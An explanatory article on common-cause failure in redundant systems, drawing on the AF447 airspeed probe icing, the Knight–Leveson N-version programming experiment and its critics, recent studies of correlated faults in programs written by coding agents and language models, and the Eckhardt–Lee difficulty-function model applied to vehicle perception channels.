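# Common-cause failure across diverse sensors and independently trained perception networks

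## Why does redundancy depend on failures not coinciding?

Engineers who cannot make one component reliable enough often install two or three that do the same job, so that the system keeps working when one fails. Aircraft and nuclear plants use this redundancy, and automated vehicles use it for perception. A car may look for pedestrians with a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, each feeding its own neural network. Redundancy helps only to the extent that the components fail at different times. A common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two or more components fail, can remove most of the benefit.

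On 1 June 2009, Air France flight AF 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. An A330 calculates its airspeed partly from the pressure of the oncoming air, which it measures with three small forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French civil aviation investigators, BEA, describes three speed systems that "function independently of each other". Each had its own probe and computer, and three separate computers controlled the probe heating. The flight control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the other two, they rejected it and averaged the remaining pair.

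This deals well with one bad probe. But that night the aircraft flew into cloud full of ice crystals, which all three probes probably took in faster than their heaters could clear them. The first reading fell at about four seconds past 2:10, a second within about a second of it, and the third at seven seconds past. BEA found no malfunction in the heating computers, and the probes met requirements stricter than the certification standard. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most. By then the pilots, who probably never understood that they had lost their airspeed readings, had stalled the aircraft. The ice made all three redundant airspeed readings fail within a few seconds, but it did not bring the aircraft down alone, as the investigators also give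 great weight to the crew's inputs and training.

Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 incidents in cruise on A330s and A340s that appeared to involve blockage of at least two probes. Repeated double blockages are hard to explain if probes fail independently.

### Channels, and what they measure

A channel is a path from sensor to output that can detect an object on its own, for example a camera plus its network. Redundancy means having more than one channel for the same task, whether or not the channels differ. Diversity means deliberately making redundant channels differ in sensor, data, design or team. The A330 measured airspeed with three instruments of the same kind, so the measurement had plenty of redundancy but very little diversity.

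The word "independent" has two meanings. When investigators write that three speed systems function independently, they mean that the systems have separate probes and computers. Systems can be separate in this way without being statistically independent, which requires that the probability of all the channels failing on the same input equal the product of their separate failure probabilities.

A car with three sensors does not necessarily have three channels. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) lists six ways to connect sensors to networks. If a single network combines the data from all three sensors into one answer, the car has one channel. If each sensor has its own network and a later step combines their answers, the car has three channels, which may or may not fail at the same time.

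Above a certain level of automation, the driver may stop watching the road, and the vehicle alone has to detect what is on it. In *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors*, Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber (2020) argue that such a vehicle needs diverse and redundant sensors to cope with all conditions, and they favour a set of camera, radar and lidar.

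A camera measures light from the scene and records the brightness at each pixel, usually in three colours and about 20 to 30 times a second. This captures shape, colour and texture, so a camera channel can read a sign or detect a brake light. A single image does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it from apparent size, movement or a second camera. A camera also depends on light from the sun, street lamps or the car's own headlights.

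Lidar sends out laser pulses, usually in the near infrared, and times their echoes. An echo that returns after a millionth of a second comes from about 150 metres away. Pulses sent in many directions produce a three-dimensional point cloud with fine angular detail. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness has little effect on it, but that light must still pass through the same air as the light reaching the camera, and through a cover that can get dirty.

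Radar works in a similar way but uses radio waves, which in cars mostly have a wavelength of about four millimetres. The delay of the echo gives the distance to an object, and the shift in its frequency gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes, which an ordinary camera cannot measure directly. Automotive radar is usually worse than lidar at separating objects that lie in nearly the same direction, so a pedestrian beside a parked van can be hard to tell from the van.

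A perception network turns these measurements into a description of the road. Developers train it on recorded sensor data to which people or other software have attached the right answers, called labels. In object detection, the network outputs a list of objects for each frame, each with a type, a box around it and a score for how strongly the network favours that answer. Other networks label every pixel, follow objects over time or mark which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a 2026 review, points out that a detection score is not automatically a calibrated probability, and that a low score does not by itself show that a sensor is failing. Developers set a threshold, and the channel reports whatever scores above it. The channel can fail to report an object that is there, called a missed detection, or report one that is not,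 called a false detection.

### The joint failure probability

Take two channels, A and B, and one kind of failure, say missing a pedestrian. For every input, write down 1 for a channel that fails and 0 for one that does not. Each channel fails with probability p. The failure correlation r is the Pearson correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros, that is, their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. For such columns the covariance is P(both fail) − p², and each standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). So

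r = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1−p)]

and, rearranged,

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1−p).

The left-hand side is the joint failure probability. The first term on the right is what independence would give, and the second is the addition for failures that coincide. (Gottschalk and colleagues use the same expression with 1−p rounded to 1, which is harmless when failures are rare.)

If each channel fails on 1 input in 10,000 and the failures are uncorrelated (r = 0), both fail on 1 in 100 million. With r = 0.01, both fail on about 1 in a million, which is about a hundred times as often as the independent calculation suggests. The correlation accounts for nearly all of these joint failures. Most fields would treat a correlation of 0.01 as negligible, and Gottschalk and colleagues remark that values this low are rare in nature, so the example is lenient.

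Dividing by p gives the same result as a conditional probability:

P(B fails, given that A has failed) = p + r(1−p).

With the same numbers this is about 1 in 99, against 1 in 10,000 under independence. Channel B is still well worth having, since it catches roughly 99 of every 100 of A's misses. But someone who assumed independence would have claimed 9,999 of every 10,000. (Reliability engineers often work with a related number, the beta factor, which is the assumed share of a channel's failures that take the redundant channel down with it.)

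Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the channels or adding a third. Suppose the developers make each channel fail a tenth as often and r stays at 0.01. The joint failure probability would fall a hundredfold under independence, but here it falls about tenfold because r·p makes up nearly all of it. Gottschalk and colleagues worked out a three-channel case in which the failures of A and B correlate at 0.01 and the third channel's failures correlate at 0.01 with the joint failures of A and B. All three fail together about 1,000 times less often than one channel alone. If p is 1 in 10,000, the probability that all three fail is about 1 in 10 million, compared with 1 in a trillion under independence.

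Two channels with no connection between them can still have correlated failures if the same conditions make both more likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of inputs come from fog, that in fog each channel misses 1 object in 100, independently of the other, and that in clear air neither misses anything. Each channel then has an overall miss probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Both miss on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of inputs, or 1 in a million, which gives a correlation r of 0.0099.

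### Two ways to combine the channels

So far the pair has failed only when both channels failed. That is right for missed detections if the car acts as soon as either channel reports an object. It is wrong for false detections under the same rule, because one phantom from one channel is then enough to make the car brake. Requiring both channels to agree before the car acts turns this round. Write m and f for each channel's probability of a missed and a false detection, and r_m and r_f for the two failure correlations:

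| The car acts when | Probability of a missed detection | Probability of a false detection |
|---|---|---|
| either channel reports | m² + r_m·m(1−m) | 2f − [f² + r_f·f(1−f)] |
| both channels report | 2m − [m² + r_m·m(1−m)] | f² + r_f·f(1−f) |

If the miss rate m and the false detection rate f are both 1 in 10,000 and both correlations are 0.01, acting on either report gives about 1 miss in a million and about 2 false detections in 10,000. Requiring agreement gives about 2 misses in 10,000 and about 1 false detection in a million. In the bottom right cell, "both" has to mean that the two phantoms appear in the same place, because phantoms on opposite sides of the road do not count as agreement. False detections can also cause harm, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may get hit from behind.

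With more than two channels, intermediate rules can require k out of n channels to report. Gottschalk and colleagues use k to balance the two errors. The A330 does something similar with its three airspeed readings, since two that agree can outvote the third. BEA looked at 13 earlier flights on which airspeed readings had become unreliable. On seven of them, an autopilot came back into use during the event, and in two of those seven, the two speeds that agreed were both wrong. Agreement is good evidence only when the channels are unlikely to be wrong in the same way at the same time.

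r_m and r_f therefore need to be counted separately. Some causes affect both. According to Goelles and colleagues, a layer of dirt, water, ice, salt or snow on a sensor's cover can hide real objects, produce objects that do not exist, or lead to the wrong type of object. Other causes affect only one. If annotators had labelled people on advertising posters as pedestrians, two networks trained on those labels might both brake for posters while missing no more real pedestrians than before. A low correlation between the networks' misses would not show whether they share this error, so a single figure for "failure correlation" is ambiguous unless the developer states which error it refers to.

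### Where a shared cause can enter

A cause can reach two channels at any point between the road and the original requirements:

- Scene: a child steps out from behind a van, which blocks the view of every sensor on the car.
- Weather: fog, rain, snow or low sun degrades several sensors during the same minutes.
- Mounting and power: a knock shifts two sensors on one bracket, or one supply fault switches both off.
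- Calibration and clock: Matos, Bernardino and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, divide calibration into intrinsic (within one sensor), extrinsic (its position relative to the others) and temporal, and an error in a shared reference position or clock puts the same object in the wrong place for several channels.
- Training data and labels: two networks learn from the same recordings, or from boxes that the same annotators drew and sometimes forgot to draw.
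- Specification: the requirements leave out a kind of object or a condition, and every channel built to them has the same gap.

The A330's probes illustrate the last line as well as the second. Airbus had gone beyond the regulations by requiring tests with ice crystals, but it had to assume a crystal size of one millimetre. BEA notes that no wind tunnel can reproduce all the conditions a crew may meet. The same tested range applied to all three probes, so a cloud outside that range would expose all of them to untested conditions at once.

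One kind of diversity usually addresses only some of these levels. Replacing a second camera with a radar changes how weather affects the pair, but doesn't address labeling errors if both networks learned from the same labels. Separate training data helps with labeling errors but not with fog. A shared specification is harder to avoid, because even separate teams normally work from the same one. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson found that programs students had written separately from one specification failed together more often than independence allows.

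## What did Knight and Leveson find?

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and votes on the output. A second copy of a program contains the same programming mistakes as the first, but a second team may not make them. By the mid-1980s Airbus controlled the slats and flaps of its A310 with two separately written programs, and Swedish State Railways used a similar pair for signals around Gothenburg. The usual reliability analysis assumed that the versions failed independently. Some supporters argued that each version would then need less testing, and one suggestion was to order versions by mail from hobbyists.

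John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, suspected that people make the same mistakes even when they work separately. Earlier experiments could not settle this. In two of them, the researchers counted an output as correct whenever both versions of a program agreed, so a shared error would have gone unnoticed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the experiment Knight and Leveson designed to test whether versions fail independently.

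### The experiment

Twenty-seven students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The task came from an aerospace company and concerned a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read up to 100 points representing radar echoes, check fifteen geometric conditions (for example, whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), combine the results and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and they sent their questions by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, all of them got the answer.

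Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Each program was given a different set, because using the same tests for all of them would have filtered out the faults they shared.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program, which had been through several million tests in an earlier project. Each run produced 241 yes/no results, only one of which was the launch decision. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of the 241 results differed from the reference or if the program crashed. The inputs represented unusual radar events. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about twenty years of use.

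The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, which is just under 1%. But the failures overlapped:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| Two or more | 1,255 |

Some overlap would occur even among independent programs. To find out how much, Knight and Leveson multiplied out the individual failure rates. This gives the probability P that two or more versions fail on one input, if failures are independent. In n tests, the number K of such inputs should then fall close to nP, with a standard deviation of √(nP(1−P)). The statistic

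z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1−P))

expresses the gap between observation and prediction in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The actual value was 100.51.

The paper does not print the predicted number nP, but it follows from z. Call it x. Since P is tiny, 1−P is practically 1, and with K = 1,255 the formula becomes

1,255 − x = 100.51 √x.

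This quadratic equation in √x has the positive solution √x ≈ 11.23, so x ≈ 126. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The experiment produced ten times as many such inputs. The 2026 Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives 127, calculated from the individual failure rates. It also points out that the normal approximation behind z is unreliable for very rare events, but this hardly matters with a gap this wide.

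The gap is much wider for inputs on which three or more versions failed. If failures were independent, the published failure rates would imply fewer than one such input in the million tested, but there were 704.

The tenfold excess is an average over pairs that behaved very differently. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times, including on every test that version 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about 0.3 failures. The failure correlation for this pair is 0.59, compared with the 0.01 that was enough to spoil the two-channel calculation earlier. Version 22, which failed most often, shared 15 failures with version 6, close to the 11 expected under independence. Because it failed so often, version 22 also accounts for about 90 of the 126 predicted coincidences. Without it, the excess over the prediction would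 be even larger.

### The mistakes they shared

The programs contained 45 faults, and in a preliminary analysis about half of these involved two or more programs. Some of the faults found in only one program were ordinary programming slips. For example, one student typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, y[i] instead of y[j], which caused the program to fail 1,297 times.

Most of the shared faults were subtler. The specification required the programs to compare angles, and four students compared the cosines of the angles instead. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers only to a limited precision, and the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees. For example, the cosines of half a degree and one degree both round to 1.000. The four programs therefore gave wrong answers in borderline cases, between 71 and 206 times each, though this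 fault made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

Another shared mistake concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect this arrangement by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the other two lie on the same side of it, the angle is zero, and if they lie on opposite sides, it is 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. But the first program was wrong every time the second was.

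Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the 180-degree fault to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities, and they believed none of the shared faults came from anything unclear or missing in it. That makes the result more worrying for anyone who relies on separate teams, because a better specification would not have prevented these errors.

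Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) continued the analysis in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They found that some programs had correlated failures even though the underlying logical errors looked quite different. They attributed this to special-case inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once, so two programmers can make mistakes in different places and still fail on the same inputs. They also concluded that minor changes to the way the students worked would probably not have reduced the correlated failures much.

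### What they claimed, and what their critics said

Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for this one program and wrote that they did not know whether the result would extend to others. The result meant that an N-version system may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independence predicts, and that a designer might need more versions to reach a given reliability target. They stated outright that it did not mean N-version programming fails to work or that nobody should use it. However, they advised against using the method in systems where failure could kill people until more evidence was available. As they later quoted it, this advice applied where the reliability analysis had assumed independence.

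Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph attacked the experiment in a series of papers and talks. Nearly five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly argued that UCLA had obtained a different result. In an experiment with six versions in six languages, the UCLA team had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. A vote compares outputs, so its reliability depends on how often versions fail on the same input, and the UCLA team had published no test of that. They also noted that later testing found five more faults, including one identical pair, a much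 higher share than before acceptance. This fits their 1986 paper's suggestion that testing removes individual slips but leaves common misunderstandings. A NASA-led group that included Kelly had since tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

Avizienis also described the Virginia and Irvine programs as casually developed. But their average failure rate was 0.0007, while Kelly's earlier programs had averaged 0.27, though Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly's test inputs may have been unusually hard. Joseph called 200 acceptance tests far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the 200 tests were only a check for the experiment. They had kept the number small to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study.

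The Virginia–Irvine specification ran to 6 pages and UCLA's to 64, which Avizienis took as a sign that UCLA's problem left more room for diversity. Knight and Leveson argued that it left less, because UCLA's specification was long from prescribing algorithms and intermediate results. The UCLA team had reported that programmers generally worked through the figures from top to bottom.

Joseph raised a better point about voting. If two of three versions fail but give different wrong answers, no wrong answer gets a majority, so in his view the system has not failed completely. Knight and Leveson objected that a system which produces no answer has failed too. That is right for a system that has to keep working, but some systems can fall back on a safe state. In Gothenburg, the signals turn red when the two programs disagree. A car can fall back this way only when slowing down or stopping is safe.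 The distinction made little difference in this experiment, because repeating the vote separately on each of the 241 results gave the same outcome. Each result is a yes or a no, so two versions that are wrong on the same one give the same wrong answer and outvote a correct third.

The objection that the participants were students is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson pointed out that UCLA had used students too, and that their own most experienced participant, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, produced several faults in common with others. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a project in which teams of more experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland wrote versions of a reactor protection program. The researchers found no design mistakes when they compared the finished versions. Every remaining fault came from an omission or ambiguity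 in the specification, and two of these faults appeared in two versions each. Experience seems to have eliminated the coding mistakes in that project, but not the shared faults.

Bishop also gives a technical reason to think that coincident failures are more common in the anti-missile program than in other programs. Its specification contains many "or" operations. The result of an "or" is true whenever at least one of its conditions is true, so an error in one condition is hidden as long as another condition is true. Errors in two versions therefore become visible on the same inputs, those where all the other conditions are false, even if the underlying errors are independent. If the correct result of the "or" is false on 1 input in 100, visible failures will coincide about 100 times as often as independence predicts. Bishop estimates that this effect could account for a factor of ten or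 a hundred in the anti-missile program, which he says may be "something of a 'worst case'".

So other software need not show the same tenfold excess. But the NASA programs, which calculated acceleration from redundant sensors and had little scope for this masking, still shared many faults. Bishop reports that voting among three of them reduced the average failure rate only fourfold.

### Three versions or one good one

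Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, accepted that versions fail together but still defended the method. The paper compares spending a budget on three ordinary versions with spending it all on one version of the highest quality. Hatton argued that, even if their failures aren't independent, three versions are better when voting reduces failures by more than the extra effort on one version would, and that the evidence favoured voting, especially where failure is expensive.

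The 1986 data suggest that using diverse versions can still improve reliability substantially, though far less than independence would predict. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, averaged over all the groups of three that the 27 programs allow. A single version failed about 700 times in a million, and a group of three with majority voting failed about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

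Hatton had also argued that the advantage of voting grows as the required reliability rises. To imitate a better development process, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from the set one by one. The improvement from voting first fell from 19-fold to 7-fold and later rose to between 25-fold and 92-fold, although the later figures were based on very few shared failures. The NASA programs, which the researchers had tested under six conditions, mostly showed the opposite trend to the one Hatton described. The improvement was only twofold in the condition where single versions were most reliable, and 64-fold and 12-fold in the two where they were least reliable. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was meant to answer this question. They concluded that nobody can tell in advance which trend a project will follow, so a developer cannot count on diversity being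 the better use of the money.

Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion from Hatton in a 2001 analysis, reported in Pike's *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009). Sha assumed a fixed budget, compared one well-funded program with three cheaper ones that vote, and almost always preferred the single program. Which of them is right depends on how much extra effort improves the reliability of one program, and the university experiments had mostly not measured this. Knight and Leveson knew of only one study that had compared N-version programming with the alternatives.

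### The experiment again, with coding agents

Cost was always the main practical objection to N-version programming, but it has largely gone now that coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct programs, can produce versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with such agents, keeping the specification, the 200 acceptance tests, the million random inputs and the definition of failure. For diversity, they used five agent systems, 23 underlying models from several companies, and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests.

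| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number predicted by independence | 126 | 115 |
| Mean failures of a single version | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures of three versions with voting | 37 | 131 |

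The agents' programs were better on average than the students' and had 3.7 times as many shared failures as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students' programs. But the 3.7 figure understates how dependent the agents' failures were, because the single worst program accounts for about 85 of the 115 predicted shared failures. Among the Pascal programs alone, independence predicts about 3 inputs on which two or more programs fail, and there were 419.

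The failure count 419 appears in the Python results, the Rust results and the voting results. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The majority was never wrong in 68% of the groups, whereas 56% of the single versions never failed. Voting also removed the very bad cases, since no group failed more than 419 times, but a large share of the groups failed exactly 419 times. The published figures fit a cluster of 18 versions that all fail on the same 419 inputs. The 5,406 groups with at least two of these versions would lose the vote on all 419 inputs, even when the third version was right. Those groups alone would produce a mean of 131 failures across all the groups, which is the mean that Ron and colleagues measured.

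The fault is another mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs the smallest circle that covers them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is far larger than necessary if the points lie almost on a line. The mistake occurred in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Some programs also had a fault similar to the 1986 cosine fault. They compared the complementary angle and got different answers at the limits of precision.

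Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is convincing for the angle fault, because the text leaves open which angle to compare. It is less convincing for the circles, where the agents seem to have made a mathematical error much like that of the students who forgot the 180-degree case. Clearer wording would help with an ambiguity, but finding a mathematical error requires a test or review that looks for it.

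They also call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, a threefold improvement, compared with 19-fold for the students' programs. If failures had been independent, the mean would have been below one. The experiment covers one small task, and each combination of agent, model and language wrote only one program, so another run could produce a different cluster.

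### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts each. They discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about twenty more that targeted extreme or boundary cases.

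To judge what voting achieves, they defined a measure called redundancy effectiveness. For a group of programs, let R₁ be the average probability that a single member solves the whole problem, R_v the probability that the majority does, and R_ind the probability that the majority would if failures were independent. Then

effectiveness = (R_v − R₁) / (R_ind − R₁).

A value of 1 means that voting improves reliability as much as it would if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it adds nothing. The value was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five, a gain of 0.03, compared with about 0.07 if failures had been independent.

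The choice of models made the biggest difference. Groups of three programs from one model reached an effectiveness of 0.27, while groups that mixed models reached 0.44. Mixing programming languages helped less, raising effectiveness from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44. Groups from the least correlated pair of models did better than random mixes, reaching 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. The strongest pair solved 97% of the problems, while GPT-OSS, a member of that pair, solved 98% alone. A developer who could identify the best model beforehand would therefore have done better to use it alone, which is close to Sha's position.

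Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on the dimensions of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged on it. A developer who compared only which tests each program failed might have thought these programs were diverse.

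The measure has an acknowledged weakness. Its independence baseline treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, and they aren't. Programs failed together even more on the boundary cases than on ordinary inputs. Some of the measured dependence may therefore come from the tests, because any two programs will tend to fail on the hard ones. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 that such differences in difficulty are enough to make separately written programs fail together, even if the programmers never influence each other.

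## Why do separately made systems fail on the same inputs?

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain the effect with two coins. Someone picks one of two conditions at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Neither coin affects the other, and each lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails in 26% of cases (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6²), rather than the 25% expected if the results were fully independent, because the condition changes the chances of both coins at once. In their model, the coins become programs and the conditions become inputs.

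### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee consider all the programs that a given development process could produce, some more probable than others. The process includes the specification, the available programmers, their tools and their tests. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x. If 60% of programs drawn this way fail on an input, its difficulty is 0.6.

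Some inputs also occur more often than others. Write E[·] for an average over inputs that takes this into account. The argument then has three steps:

1. A randomly drawn program fails on a randomly drawn input with probability p = E[θ], the average difficulty.
2. Now fix one input x and draw two programs separately. Neither draw affects the other, so both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)².
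3. Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

The last step is the definition of variance. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two separately made programs fail together more often on average than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams have no contact.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates this with five inputs and four possible programs. Input x₁ makes up 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. Inputs x₂ to x₅ occur with probabilities 0.001, 0.004, 0.0045 and 0.0005.

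| Program | Probability that a team writes it | Fails on | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | x₂, x₄ | 0.0055 |
| 2 | 0.2 | x₃, x₄ | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.4 | x₃, x₄ | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.3 | x₅ | 0.0005 |

Programs 1, 2 and 3 all fail on x₄, so its difficulty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. The average difficulty over all inputs is 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be 0.000034. The true probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. A second program has a 0.58% chance of failing on a random input, but a 64% chance if the first program failed on that input, because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard.

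Programs that rarely fail can therefore still be strongly dependent, if their failures are concentrated on a few hard inputs. If every input had a difficulty of 0.3, the programs would fail often but independently.

The model does not specify why an input is hard, so it covers both shared mistakes and unrelated mistakes that cause failures on the same input. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, an analysis of 20 redundant programs, found both kinds.

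Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they tried distributions they thought plausible. In one, about 99% of inputs cause no programmer to fail, and the hardest inputs cause 10% to fail. A single program then fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Majority voting among five programs makes failures about 100 times less frequent, but would make them more than 100,000 times less frequent if the programs failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, rather than the five needed if failures were independent.

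On an input with a difficulty above 0.5, most programs are wrong, so adding more programs to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no number of programs can bring the failure probability below 5 in a million. If no input has a difficulty above 0.5, voting beats a single program on average, but the failure probability may fall slowly as programs are added. Ron and colleagues' results suggested that 18 of their 48 agent-written programs failed on the same 419 inputs, which would put the difficulty of those inputs at about 0.375. At that difficulty, a single program is wrong 38% of the time, a majority of three 32% and a majority of five 28%.

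### Two different processes

So far both programs have come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for two different ones, for example with different programming languages or test methods. Each process has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The two programs still fail independently on any fixed input, so both fail on x with probability θ_A(x)·θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives

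P(both fail) = p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when process A tends to do badly on inputs that process B handles well, and vice versa. The pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

It is doubtful that difficulty functions are ever negatively correlated in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for the Knight–Leveson programs and found it positive. It was negative in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted the errors deliberately. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived and point out that the calculation needed 13 programs made by one method and 29 by the other. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

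Different processes can help even if the covariance is positive. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

E[θ_A·θ_B] ≤ ½ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

A pair with one program from method A and one from method B therefore fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair, but it can fail together more often than the better of those two pairs. Littlewood and colleagues warn that if B's programs are much less reliable, a developer who picks B because it differs from A may end up with a worse system than two A programs.

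The processes also have to differ in which inputs are hard for them, and this is difficult to tell from the outside. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers using one language model to check another's code. It calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence because vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. It recommends measuring the correlation and remeasuring it whenever a model changes.

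Under majority voting, three different channels can fail more often than three copies of one channel. Suppose fog, glare and darkness each make up 1% of inputs. One channel always fails in fog and glare, another in glare and darkness, and the third in darkness and fog. Each channel fails on 2% of inputs, so three copies of any one channel would also be wrong on 2%. With the three different channels, two fail in each condition, so the majority is wrong on 3%. If the car instead acts whenever any channel reports an object, the diverse set never misses one in these conditions, while the three copies still miss on 2% of inputs. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix in two-out-of-three systems.

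### Two channels in fog

R. P. Hughes had published similar mathematics for hardware in 1987. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) illustrates it with two emergency cooling pumps of the same design. The pumps may fail independently in any given environment, but some environments make all such pumps more likely to fail. In the worst case, every pump fails in 10% of environments and none fails in the rest, so a second pump adds nothing. Littlewood extended the model to two different types of component and got the same covariance formula as before, with environments in place of inputs.

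The earlier fog example followed the same reasoning but assumed that the channels miss nothing in clear air. Suppose instead that two channels of the same kind each miss an object with probability 0.0001 in clear air and 0.1 in fog, which again occurs 1% of the time. Within each kind of weather they fail independently. Then

- each channel misses with probability 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011
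- both miss with probability 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0001.

The product of the separate probabilities is about 0.0000012, so the two channels miss together about 83 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. About 91% of the first channel's misses happen in fog. Learning that it has missed something therefore raises the probability of fog from 1% to 91%, and the probability that the second channel also misses to about 1 in 11.

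If both channels missed a tenth as often in clear air, each would miss only 8% less often overall, and the probability that both miss would stay at practically 0.0001. Littlewood objects to the beta factor, which treats common failures as a fixed share of all failures, because making each channel more reliable may leave the common failures unchanged and so increase their share.

If we replace one channel with a different kind that misses with probability 0.001 in clear air and 0.002 in fog, the new channel's overall miss probability is 0.00101. This is about the same as the old channel's, although the new one is ten times worse in clear air. The probability that both channels miss falls to about 0.0000021, which is 48 times lower than before and about 1.9 times the product of their overall miss probabilities. The failures are still not independent, because both channels do worse in fog.

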